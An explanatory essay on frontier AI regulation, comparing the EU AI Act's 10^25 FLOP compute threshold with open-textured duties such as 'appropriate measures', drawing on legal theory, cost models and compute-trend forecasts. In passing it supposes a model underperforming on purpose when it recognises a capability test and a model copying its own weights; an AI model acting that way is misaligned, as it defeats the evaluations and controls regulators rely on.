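# Open-textured duties and fixed compute thresholds in frontier AI regulation

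## What rules, open-textured duties and thresholds are, and how each goes out of date

Frontier AI regulation is the part of technology law that covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. It has to settle which models are covered and what their developers must do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a number to help settle the first question and mostly words to settle the second. A general-purpose model counts as a "systemic-risk" model, which gives its developer extra safety duties, if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still lists that figure. The duties are worded more generally. Developers should take "appropriate measures along the entire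 model's lifecycle", according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds that developers' risk assessments and safeguards should be "proportionate to the risks". AI capabilities change much faster than the EU amends its statutes, so it matters whether the number or the general wording continues to serve its purpose better.

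Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip that performs a million billion FLOPs every second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, so developers train on thousands of chips at once. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total beforehand as about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would slightly exceed the EU threshold of 10^25. Under the Act's recital on the threshold, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the count includes pre-training on general data, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data for training.

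Compute is a measurable proxy for what lawmakers care about. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk.

A rule is a legal requirement whose content is fixed before anyone acts, such as a speed limit. An open-textured duty, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets its exact content only when someone applies it to a case. Legal writers usually call such a duty a "standard", but in this field the word can be confused with a technical standard, which is a detailed specification from a standards body that firms can follow to show that they comply. Schuett and colleagues treat the difference between rules and open-textured duties as a spectrum. One end is the demand that AI systems "should be safe and secure", and the other is a requirement to fine-tune models with reinforcement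 learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. The fine-tuning requirement is a rule even though it contains no number, but numerical rules are the most precise kind.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers get the phrase "open texture" mainly from the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who explained it with a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is harder to say whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes. Every general word has a core of clear cases surrounded by what Hart called a penumbra of doubtful ones.

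In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart traced the problem to two handicaps of lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their own aims are partly undecided. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to the park. Whoever wrote the ban on vehicles had chosen quiet over motor traffic, but had never weighed quiet against children's play. Someone has to do that when the toy car turns up, and their decision settles what "vehicle" means for this rule. Hart did not think better drafting should abolish such choices, because a lawmaker who freezes the word's meaning decides later cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

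Lawmakers can see from the start that some activities involve cases too varied for any rule. Hart described two ways to regulate them. A legislature can require a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work and have an agency specify what that means for each industry, preferably before it penalises anyone. Or it can rely on common judgment, as negligence law does with reasonable care. People then decide for themselves what care is reasonable, and may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they were wrong. "Appropriate measures" is a standard of this kind. Nearly all cases fall in its penumbra, but a developer that releases a very capable model without any testing has clearly not taken appropriate measures on any reading.

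Lon Fuller replied to Hart with the example of a military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but keeping it out would do little to protect anyone's peace. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers another of Fuller's examples. A railway station bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger was asleep by any definition, so the rule clearly applies, even though the result is silly.

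For compute thresholds, Fuller's side of the debate matters more. The 10^25 line has a small penumbra of unclear cases, mostly about what counts as training. Its main weakness is that a model, like Fuller's sleeping passenger, can indisputably cross the line and yet pose no risk that lawmakers had in mind.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, separates Hart's open texture from an older idea of the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who coined the term. Drafters can reduce the uncertainty Hart described, e.g. by stating whether bicycles count as vehicles, much as the AI Act's recital settles that synthetic data generation counts towards training compute. Waismann meant that cases can always arise that nobody foresaw when writing a definition, which drafters cannot prevent. The contrast is slightly unfair to Hart, who used his toy car example to illustrate a case that a lawmaker did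 not or could not imagine. But it is useful for AI, where much of the difficulty comes from techniques that did not exist when the rules were drafted.

### Vagueness and proportionality

Proportionality is a relation between the burden of a measure and the risk it addresses, so what counts as proportionate would differ between models even if every word in the law were perfectly clear. This is a different problem from vagueness: a word is vague when it is unclear what it covers. Critics often dismiss both "appropriate" and "proportionate", which tend to appear together, as vague.

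Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, set out the test in three parts. A measure must be suitable for its aim, it must be necessary for that aim, and its burden must not be excessive in relation to the aim. Take a developer whose model can help people work with dangerous pathogens:

- A warning in the terms of use fails on suitability, since it would stop almost nobody.
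- A block on every biology question is suitable. It fails on necessity if a filter that catches only the dangerous questions works equally well.
- Suppose the filter lets some dangerous questions through and only the full block stops them all. The block is then necessary, and what remains is whether closing off a whole science is too high a price. For a model that adds nothing to a textbook it plainly is. For a model that could guide a novice through the entire process, it may not be.

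What proportionality requires changes with the model's capability while the text of the law stays the same, which is its main attraction for anyone writing law for a changing technology. But someone has to reassess what is proportionate for each new model, and at first the developer does this. Oliver and colleagues tried to limit the guesswork by suggesting "if-then" requirements, under which a model with a given capability must have specified safeguards, making the duty somewhat more like a rule.

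### Triggers and duties

A trigger is the test that determines whether a law applies to a model or a firm. A threshold is a numerical trigger. A duty is what the law requires of those it covers. Triggers and duties can each be numerical or open-textured, which makes four combinations, and the EU's regime contains all of them.

| | Written as a number | Written in words |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger: who is covered** | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute (AI Act) | "High impact capabilities" (AI Act) |
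| **Duty: what they owe** | Give the regulator access to the safety framework within five business days (Code of Practice) | Take "appropriate measures"; ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" (AI Act) |

The safety framework in the table is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses serious risks and which safeguards it will apply at each level of risk. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

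Much of the argument over "compute thresholds versus appropriate measures" compares a numerical trigger (the top left cell) with an open-textured duty (the bottom right cell). A trigger determines which developers are covered, while a duty determines what they must do. A developer needs to know whether it is covered before it has to comply, sometimes before training starts. Schuett and colleagues note that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so a trigger that depends on them cannot easily support duties that begin earlier. A developer can estimate compute in advance, which is a good reason to use a number in the trigger but has no bearing on whether the duties should be numerical.

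It is fairer to compare triggers with triggers and duties with duties. The open-textured alternative to the 10^25 FLOP trigger is "high impact capabilities", and the Act uses both by presuming that a model above the compute threshold has such capabilities. The Code's duties also include both fixed and open periods. A developer that has reviewed its framework must update it "without undue delay", and must then give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. Samwald and colleagues combine the two forms in a single duty, under which a developer must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework no longer works. An unexpected change can therefore require an early review, but a developer that never finds such grounds must still review the framework every 12 months.

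Only some numbers in rules can go out of date. Hart observed that it hardly matters which side of the road the law prescribes, as long as it prescribes one. A deadline of five business days is similarly arbitrary. Six would work as well, and no advance in AI will make five wrong. But a threshold of 10^25 FLOP rests on an empirical judgment about which models are dangerous, and that judgment can become wrong as AI changes.

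The rows also affect each other. If duties are proportionate, a trigger that covers too many models does limited damage, because the developer of a harmless model owes little beyond an assessment and some paperwork. But proportionate duties don't help when a trigger covers too few models, because developers owe no duties for models outside the law. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold.

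### What it means for a law to age

The "pacing problem" is the mismatch between technology that changes quickly and legislatures, agencies and courts that do not, which leaves some activities under outdated rules and others under none. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, applies it to AI and regards soft law, i.e. non-binding instruments such as codes and guidelines, as the least bad response. Bennett Moses is wary of describing law and technology as in a race, and attributes legal problems to the new things that technology lets people do. These problems are of four types: a need for new law, uncertainty about how old law applies, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose justification has disappeared. By contrast, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents hasty legislation as a greater danger than slow legislation, because it produces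 tailored but brittle rules when the general tools of the common law are already available. Reasonable care is one such tool, so this argument favours open-textured duties over thresholds.

A legal provision goes out of date when it serves its purpose less well because the world has changed and the text has not. Faults it had when it was enacted are not part of this. Bennett Moses notes that lawmakers often knowingly accept a poor fit in exchange for clarity or a political compromise.

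A number goes out of date by becoming over-inclusive, catching cases that do not need regulating, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. Bennett Moses illustrates both with the ban on vehicles in the park. It would catch future "bubble cars" that make no noise and bounce harmlessly off people, and might miss "hover cars" that roar over the park without driving through it. A real example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying. Congress wrote it with digital tapes in mind, and it became largely irrelevant once people copied music over the internet.

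The EU's threshold appears to be becoming over-inclusive. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 33 in July 2025. One company can have several models above the threshold, so the overshoot is smaller than it looks. Still, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said the threshold may have been right when the Act passed, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. The threshold can also be under-inclusive at the same time. If better algorithms give a model the same capabilities for less compute, a dangerous model can stay below the threshold while harmless ones exceed it. The Act's drafters expected something like this, and the European Commission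 must amend the thresholds when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make it necessary.

Open-textured duties go out of date less visibly, because their wording still looks current. One way this happens is that their meaning changes. Under the Code, "appropriate" will often mean at least the state of the art, the best methods available at the time. The drafters intended the duty to become stricter as methods improve, so that is not ageing, but the duty may weaken if the leading developers all become laxer together. The Code offers some protection against this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must do so beforehand, so that they cannot relax their limits just before a release. This is less effective at stopping them from relaxing their limits gradually, from one version of a framework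 to the next.

A duty can also stay unsettled if courts don't rule on it. Courts gave "reasonable care" its meaning by deciding a great many cases and treating the earlier ones as precedents. Without such decisions, "appropriate" is as uncertain in its fifth year as in its first, and the models it applies to have changed in the meantime. More general wording doesn't solve the problem. Bennett Moses imagines replacing a requirement for a particular type of car brake with a required stopping distance, then with ever broader safety goals, and finally with a duty on everyone to preserve human life. No invention could make that last duty obsolete, but it wouldn't change how carmakers build cars.

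A duty can also go unenforced. Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office writing in a personal capacity, thinks the Code's success will depend on whether the office has the staff and political backing to use its powers. It is harder for outsiders to tell when a duty is out of date than when a threshold is, because a threshold can be checked against a list of models and estimates of their compute. To check a duty, they need to know which safeguards the regulator accepted from year to year, and developers send much of that information to the AI Office in confidence.

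## When it pays to fix the content of a law in advance

Rules and open-textured duties differ in when their content is set. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues on economic grounds that the choice between them depends largely on whether it costs less to study a problem once in advance or to study each case as it arises.

### What precision costs

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) argues that lawmakers should add detail to a law until the cost of the next detail exceeds its benefit. Detail makes the law more predictable. People who know where the line is can stay on the right side of it without giving up lawful activities nearby, and they have less to argue about in court. But detailed laws are harder to draft, because legislators have to gather information and agree on wording, and agreement gets harder the more legislators there are. Precise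 laws also fit some cases badly and go out of date sooner. Lawmakers who list the relevant circumstances have to amend the list when circumstances change, whereas a standard such as "reasonable care" can usually stay as it is.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, pointed out that "precision" combines several qualities that can conflict. Suppose an aviation regulator wants to stop older pilots from flying airliners once they become unsafe. It could ban everyone from flying them after age sixty. All pilots would understand the ban and any clerk could apply it, but it would ground many healthy pilots and miss some sick younger ones. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of accidents would match the aim exactly, but pilots and inspectors would disagree about whom it covers. The regulator could also publish a formula that combines dozens of medical measurements.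 This formula would be clear and match the aim fairly well, but applying it would take a lot of work.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP resembles an age limit for airline pilots, since both fix a number in advance. The American age limit suggests how long such a number can stay in law after the evidence no longer supports it. Regulators set it at 60 in 1959, and Congress raised it to 65 only in 2007.

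Kaplow's main contribution was to show how much the choice between a rule and an open-textured duty depends on how often the law will be applied. Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers must investigate every situation they want to cover, including some that never arise. But open-textured duties cost more to apply, because each firm has to predict what the duty will require and each regulator or judge has to decide. Lawmakers pay to write a rule once, while the cost of applying a duty recurs with every case. Thousands of garages dispose of used engine oil in the same few ways, so it makes sense to study those ways once and write a rule for all of them. If a laboratory produces an unusual chemical once a decade, it is cheaper to require safe disposal and work out what that involves when the case arises.

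For a fixed rule to be worthwhile, the cases it covers also have to be similar. Car accidents are common, but a particular combination of weather, road, traffic and driver error may never recur, which is one reason drivers face both speed limits and a duty of reasonable care. In frontier AI, reporting a serious incident to a regulator is much the same task for every developer. Deciding whether a new model's safeguards against misuse by bioterrorists are good enough is rarer and differs from model to model.

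A firm can look up a fixed rule cheaply, so it probably will. It may need expensive advice to learn what an open-textured duty requires, and some firms will guess instead. A fixed rule can therefore lead to better conduct than an open-textured duty even if the rule fits its purpose slightly worse, because more firms know what it requires.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is fixed from how complex that content is. Rules can be very complex, as tax codes are, and a judge can apply an open-textured duty by looking at only one or two facts. When a crude rule fits worse than a sensitive judgement, some of the poor fit comes from the rule's simplicity, but critics often blame the decision to fix it in advance. The EU's presumption rests on a single variable, but lawmakers could have fixed a formula that also used training data and test scores. Even the most elaborate formula, however,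 can't use facts that nobody knew when lawmakers wrote it, and in AI there are many such facts.

### How precedent turns a duty into a rule

A regulator's decisions can make an open-textured duty more specific over time. Suppose a law requires "adequate" protection for a model's weights, the learned parameters that a thief could use to run the model. The regulator first finds that a developer fell short by letting any employee copy the weights to a laptop, so every other developer now knows to prevent that. In a second case, the regulator accepts a system in which two people must approve each copy. After twenty decisions, a lawyer can list what a developer needs to do, and developers will treat the list as a rule even though the statute still says only "adequate". *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) discusses precedent and other legal interpretations as ways legal commands evolve.

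Precedent narrows the economic difference between a fixed rule and an open-textured duty. If lawmakers leave a duty open, nobody has to settle questions that never come up, and whoever settles the others has a real case to look at. But those who act before the first decision have to guess what the duty requires, and the public bears the risk if they guess badly. Writing a rule is therefore most useful in the early years of a law, which is also when lawmakers know least about what to put in it.

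Clarifying a duty through precedent requires published decisions and questions that recur. Frontier AI may lack enough of both, because much of the evidence is confidential and the questions change with the models. For example, a decision about employees with laptops gives little guidance on a model that might copy its own weights. Precedents can also go out of date just as statutes can, and with less warning, because a legislature can give a rule an expiry date but a precedent normally lasts until somebody challenges it.

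### A worked example

A simple model shows how frequency and obsolescence interact. All of its figures are invented for illustration.

A rule costs €6m to write and must be replaced every two years, so writing costs €3m a year. It also does €2m of harm a year as it goes out of date, bringing the total to €5m a year however many firms it covers. Case-by-case judgement under an open-textured duty costs €0.1m per decision, and each firm needs four decisions a year, so the duty costs €0.4m per firm per year.

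| Firms covered | Rule, per year | Case-by-case judgement, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €5m | €2m |
| 10 | €5m | €4m |
| 15 | €5m | €6m |
| 200 | €5m | €80m |

With these made-up figures, the rule and judgement cost the same at 12.5 firms. Judgement is cheaper when there are fewer firms, and at 200 firms it costs 16 times as much as the rule. For the 5 to 15 companies that the EU Code's drafters had in mind, either could be cheaper, and the number of covered models is growing.

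Faster technical change raises the break-even point. If the rule lasted only six months, writing would cost €12m a year and the total would be €14m, so a rule would be justified only with more than 35 firms. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, formally model the same two factors, obsolescence and the volume of litigation. The example also suggests that a regulator should tolerate a somewhat outdated rule. Rewriting it every year would cost €6m, more than the current €5m, even if doing so removed all the harm.

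Precedent also raises the break-even point. Suppose nine in ten decisions repeat a question that an earlier case has settled, and each of those costs a tenth as much as a new one. Case-by-case judgement for 200 firms then costs about €15m rather than €80m. The break-even point rises to about 66 firms, so a rule is still much cheaper for 200.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a stale rule does the same total harm whether it covers ten firms or 200. If the harm were instead €0.2m per firm, the rule would cost €43m a year for 200 firms, still about half the cost of judgement. More seriously, the model includes the harm from stale rules but not from bad judgements. A single decision to accept weak safeguards on a dangerous AI model could do more damage than all the costs in the table combined. A stale rule could let the same AI model through, and nobody knows which is more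 likely. The model is therefore a better guide to routine requirements than to the few decisions on which a catastrophe might depend.

It also assumes that a regulator can make as many decisions as it needs at €0.1m each. With 200 firms, the regulator would need to make 800 decisions a year. If its staff were limited, as the AI Office's may be, it would make fewer, and the saving would come from leaving safeguards unexamined.

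Another omitted factor favours open-textured duties. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* considers a regulator that doesn't know how much its requirements would cost firms. Under a rule, it has to set the level of care without knowing those costs. Under an open-textured duty, firms act first, and the regulator can use their behaviour to infer their costs and choose a more suitable level. But firms that guessed wrong have to pay to adjust, so waiting to set the level is more attractive when adjustment is cheap. An AI developer can tighten a filter on users' questions fairly easily, but retraining a model or moving it to a more secure data centre takes far longer. Firms may also act strategically, e.g. by doing little at first so that safeguards look more expensive than they are.

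Finally, the model allows only one form for the whole law. Lawmakers can instead go through the requirements one at a time, fixing the common, predictable ones in advance and leaving the others to judgement.

### Nine safety practices

Schuett and colleagues do this for frontier AI. They compare rules with principle-based regulation, in which the law states broad duties and firms work out how to meet them under supervision. Much of their comparison follows the economists, but they add several points about incentives and responsibility:

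- Policymakers can impose a broad duty before anyone knows what adequate behaviour looks like, but they can't write a sensible rule until they know.
- If a rule fails to serve its purpose, policymakers are responsible. Under a broad duty firms share the responsibility, and it can become unclear who is to blame.
- Rules give firms little reason to invent better safeguards and can lead them to tick boxes. Broad duties reward invention, but cautious firms may do too much and bold ones too little.

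The comparison also rates broad duties as "usually not over- or under-inclusive". That is true of their wording, but in practice a regulator with poor information can demand too much from one developer and too little from another.

Schuett and colleagues distinguish three increasingly specific levels of regulation. Legislatures pass statutes, agencies issue regulations under them, and standards bodies write voluntary technical standards. A rule-based regime can have a fairly general statute, as long as its regulations are specific. In a principle-based regime, the regulations are general too, and even the technical standards add only a little detail.

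Policymakers first set a limit on how specific a requirement should be. That limit depends on how well they understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely firms' interests match the public's. They then decide who should fill in the detail, based on who has the expertise, can update the text quickly, has sound incentives, and can be overruled. A standards body dominated by industry, for example, may be a poor choice even if it has the best engineers.

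Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine practices that the UK government listed before its AI Safety Summit in 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Fairly general | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Fairly general, even in technical standards | The science is young, and developers know their own models best |
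| Reporting to governments and others | Quite specific | It is fairly clear what to ask for, and firms have reasons to withhold it |
| Security, including model weights | In between | AI security is new, but national security experts know how to deal with sophisticated attackers |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Software companies have long experience of such schemes |
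| Marking AI-generated content | Fairly specific | Standards from other fields can be adapted |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly general | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite general | The best techniques keep changing |
| Checking training data | Quite general | Nobody knows the full range of risks that data can create |

Capability testing shows most clearly why detailed rules can fail. Giving a model tools, trying different prompts and fine-tuning it can reveal abilities that a simple test misses, and the best approach differs between models. If a regulation prescribed one test procedure, a developer could follow it exactly and still miss a dangerous ability that a newer method would have found.

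The practices for which Schuett and colleagues favour specific rules mostly concern information or borrow from older fields. A regulator can say in detail what developers must report, but it is harder to say whether their safeguards are good enough, and for safeguards they mostly prefer general wording. For AI-generated content, they favour fairly specific requirements because other fields have useful models, but want looser ones for new problems such as identifying content from AI agents. They describe their framework as "a rather coarse tool" and say they are very uncertain about exactly where each practice falls between general and specific.

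"From Principles to Rules" makes three recommendations. Policymakers should initially require developers to follow broad duties, such as reducing risks to "an acceptable level". Regulators and independent third parties should watch closely how developers do so. A developer might have to submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments should also urgently build up the expertise to judge what developers give them, because without this oversight and expertise the broad duties would amount to little more than self-regulation.

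Schuett and colleagues expect frontier AI regulation to become more rule-based over time as good practices emerge. US nuclear regulation instead began with detailed rules and moved towards broader goals from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. But Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, because the US military developed the technology first, while AI regulators begin with less.

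### The seven assumptions in late 2026

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on seven assumptions, and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them turned out to be doubtful. Most still look sound in late 2026. The two that have weakened most are that safety practices are still at an early stage and that developers can cope with uncertainty.

**A. Risks are poorly understood and change rapidly.** When Schuett and colleagues wrote, the leading models were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, and the risk assessments they cited had found that existing systems did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological attacks. Developers have since released several generations of much stronger models, so the risks are certainly still changing. Some are better understood than they were, such as the use of AI to find software flaws. Better understanding of a risk favours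 writing a rule for it, but only if the risk stays stable long enough to make the rule worthwhile.

Where safety practice has settled, lawmakers can write specific rules without much risk of requiring the wrong thing. Procedures are now more settled than they were, and the EU's Code of Practice already fixes some of them, such as the yearly review of safety frameworks. Practice is still nascent on harder questions, such as how much testing is enough or whether a safeguard will withstand a determined attacker.

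Developers are best placed to innovate on safety because they still have the strongest models, the most computing power and many of the leading researchers. Rules fixed in advance give them little reason to innovate. This drawback would matter less, and rules would become more attractive, if universities and independent laboratories could do comparable work. Outsiders can already design tests, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

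**D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.** Nothing suggests that this has changed, since developers still compete to release stronger models and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Schuett and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether this favours broad duties or rules. Firms that can't be trusted to interpret a broad duty may also exploit loopholes in a rule. If firms wanted what the public wants, there would be less need for rules, so Schuett and colleagues' general statement that doubtful assumptions favour rules doesn't hold for this assumption.

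**E. Regulators have limited expertise and information.** Government bodies such as the UK's AI Safety Institute, which was new when the chapter was written, have since gained experience of testing frontier models. But a testing institute is not a regulator, so its knowledge helps enforcement only if it reaches the people who enforce. If this assumption fails, the case for rules becomes only slightly stronger, because a better-informed regulator could write better rules but could also make better judgements under a broad duty.

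**F. Regulators are better at assessing companies' practices than at writing detailed rules.** The case for broad duties depends most on this assumption, which is hard to test without a long record of regulators' decisions. Checking a proposal plausibly takes less expertise than devising one, but the difference may be small for a safety case, because the developer chooses the argument and holds most of the evidence, and the regulator has to find what is missing. If regulators can't do this, developers in effect decide what a broad duty requires. That is a reason to prefer rules that an official can check without judging the model, such as a requirement to have outside testers. It isn't a reason to prefer detailed technical rules, which such a regulator would probably write badly.

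**G. Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.** Schuett and colleagues had in mind a handful of rich companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies can still afford the lawyers and safety staff that a broad duty requires, but smaller developers that cross the compute threshold may not be able to. If they can't, that favours giving them rules, or at least simple instructions that count as compliance. Lawmakers could also change the trigger so that the law no longer covers these developers. That makes sense if their models pose little risk, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

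### The case for rules

Some of the best arguments for rules have little to do with drafting costs. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) discusses what rules achieve and where they fail, and several of its points apply to frontier AI.

Fixed rules give developers certainty, which matters to a company about to spend hundreds of millions of euros on training, because it wants to know what it will have to do before release. Rules also apply equally to all firms, because an official applying a fixed requirement has no reason to consider whether the developer is a national champion or a foreign rival. And compliance is easy to check, sometimes even for outsiders. A journalist can find out whether a company published a required document by the deadline, but not whether its safeguards were "appropriate".

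Rules also help officials resist pressure. If a developer wants to release a model because its competitors have just released theirs, and ministers are keen for it to succeed, an official with a clear rule can say that the law leaves no choice. Under a broad duty, the official has to defend a personal judgement against the company's experts, who know the model far better. This may be the best reason to want rules in frontier AI, because there are so few developers and each is rich and politically important.

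Defenders of broad duties reply that certainty is worth less if lawmakers will soon have to change the rule, and that a developer who knows exactly what an outdated rule requires may still release an unsafe model. Applying the same test to every model can have unequal effects, since the test may be pointless for one model and too weak for another. Requirements that are easy to check can also be easy to game. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so the cars met a numerical limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. Similarly, a developer could train its model to do badly on a fixed test for dangerous capabilities, or the model itself might underperform when it recognised a test.

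The case for fixed rules is weaker on political pressure. Companies can still lobby over the content of a rule, and an official who thinks a rule is silly can quietly stop enforcing it. But lobbying over a general rule is easier to see than a private argument about one model, and the result also applies to competitors. Lawmakers can get part of this protection without fixing the safeguards themselves, for instance by requiring a safety case a set number of days before release and making the regulator publish its reasons for accepting it.

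## Why a training-compute threshold drifts away from the models it was meant to catch

A compute threshold can become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive because it stays fixed while developers' spending and methods change. Ordinary models exceed it as spending rises, and better methods allow developers to train capable models with less compute than the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models, but also more of the capable ones.

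### Estimating training compute

Engineers usually write the estimate of training compute as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

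Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold but well below 10^26, the threshold in California's frontier AI law and in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force.

Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N includes only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but training it took less than a tenth of the compute, and it falls below the EU threshold.

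Another method estimates training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations in a year would take about 1,000 chips, or about 2,500 at the roughly 40% of full speed that large training runs often reach. A cloud provider can make this calculation without knowing anything about the model.

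### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the best-known defence of compute thresholds. They argue that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to pose more risk. All three links are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

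Supporters of a training-compute threshold defend it mainly on practical grounds. Because a developer can estimate compute in advance, a regulator can ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the weights. Cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design or training data. Compute is also harder to game than a test score, because a developer that trains the same design on less compute gets a worse model.

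Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7m and of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70m, so thresholds at those levels spared universities and most start-ups. That protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would reduce the chip cost of a 10^25 FLOP run to about $3m by late 2026.

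Regulators also liked that so few companies trained models at this scale, but that was partly because others chose not to. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use under half of the world's AI compute. Many other organisations have enough chips to cross the threshold if they decide to train a large model.

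### Ordinary models rise above the line

Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the largest training run would equal about a tenth of the largest run's compute 20 months later.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They projected how much compute developers would devote to training each year, divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and counted the models above the threshold. They expected between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. When they wrote, in April 2025, about 30 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26.

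The most recent public count appears to be Prović's, of about 33 models in July 2025. To get from 30 models to the forecast range, developers would have to add 20 to 75 a year on average. The count rose by three in three months, which is slower, but both counts are approximate and developers announce some models late. Growth should also speed up as more companies reach the necessary scale. The forecast is still plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it against a full count for 2026.

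The number of models above a threshold also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80, and over 200 by 2030. These figures cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record on some test, and count all versions from one large training run as a single model. Above a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models but considered only 156 of them notable. A regulator that had to deal with every released version would have a longer list.

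In November 2026, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher, and argued that small developers would bear costs that large ones could easily absorb. Heim and Koessler had anticipated part of this objection. They thought regulators should raise a threshold if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk, or if it begins to burden companies with few resources.

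### Dangerous capabilities sink below it

Efficiency gains are hard to measure because AI tests become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have rarely been tested on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the tests that some models have in common to place all models and tests on one scale. This makes it possible to compare how much compute developers needed for the same capability in different years. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

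If that continues, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 / 6^t after t years. It will need only 10^25 when 6^t equals 10, i.e. after about 1.3 years, or 15 months. The answer depends a good deal on the rate:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for the required compute to fall tenfold |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |

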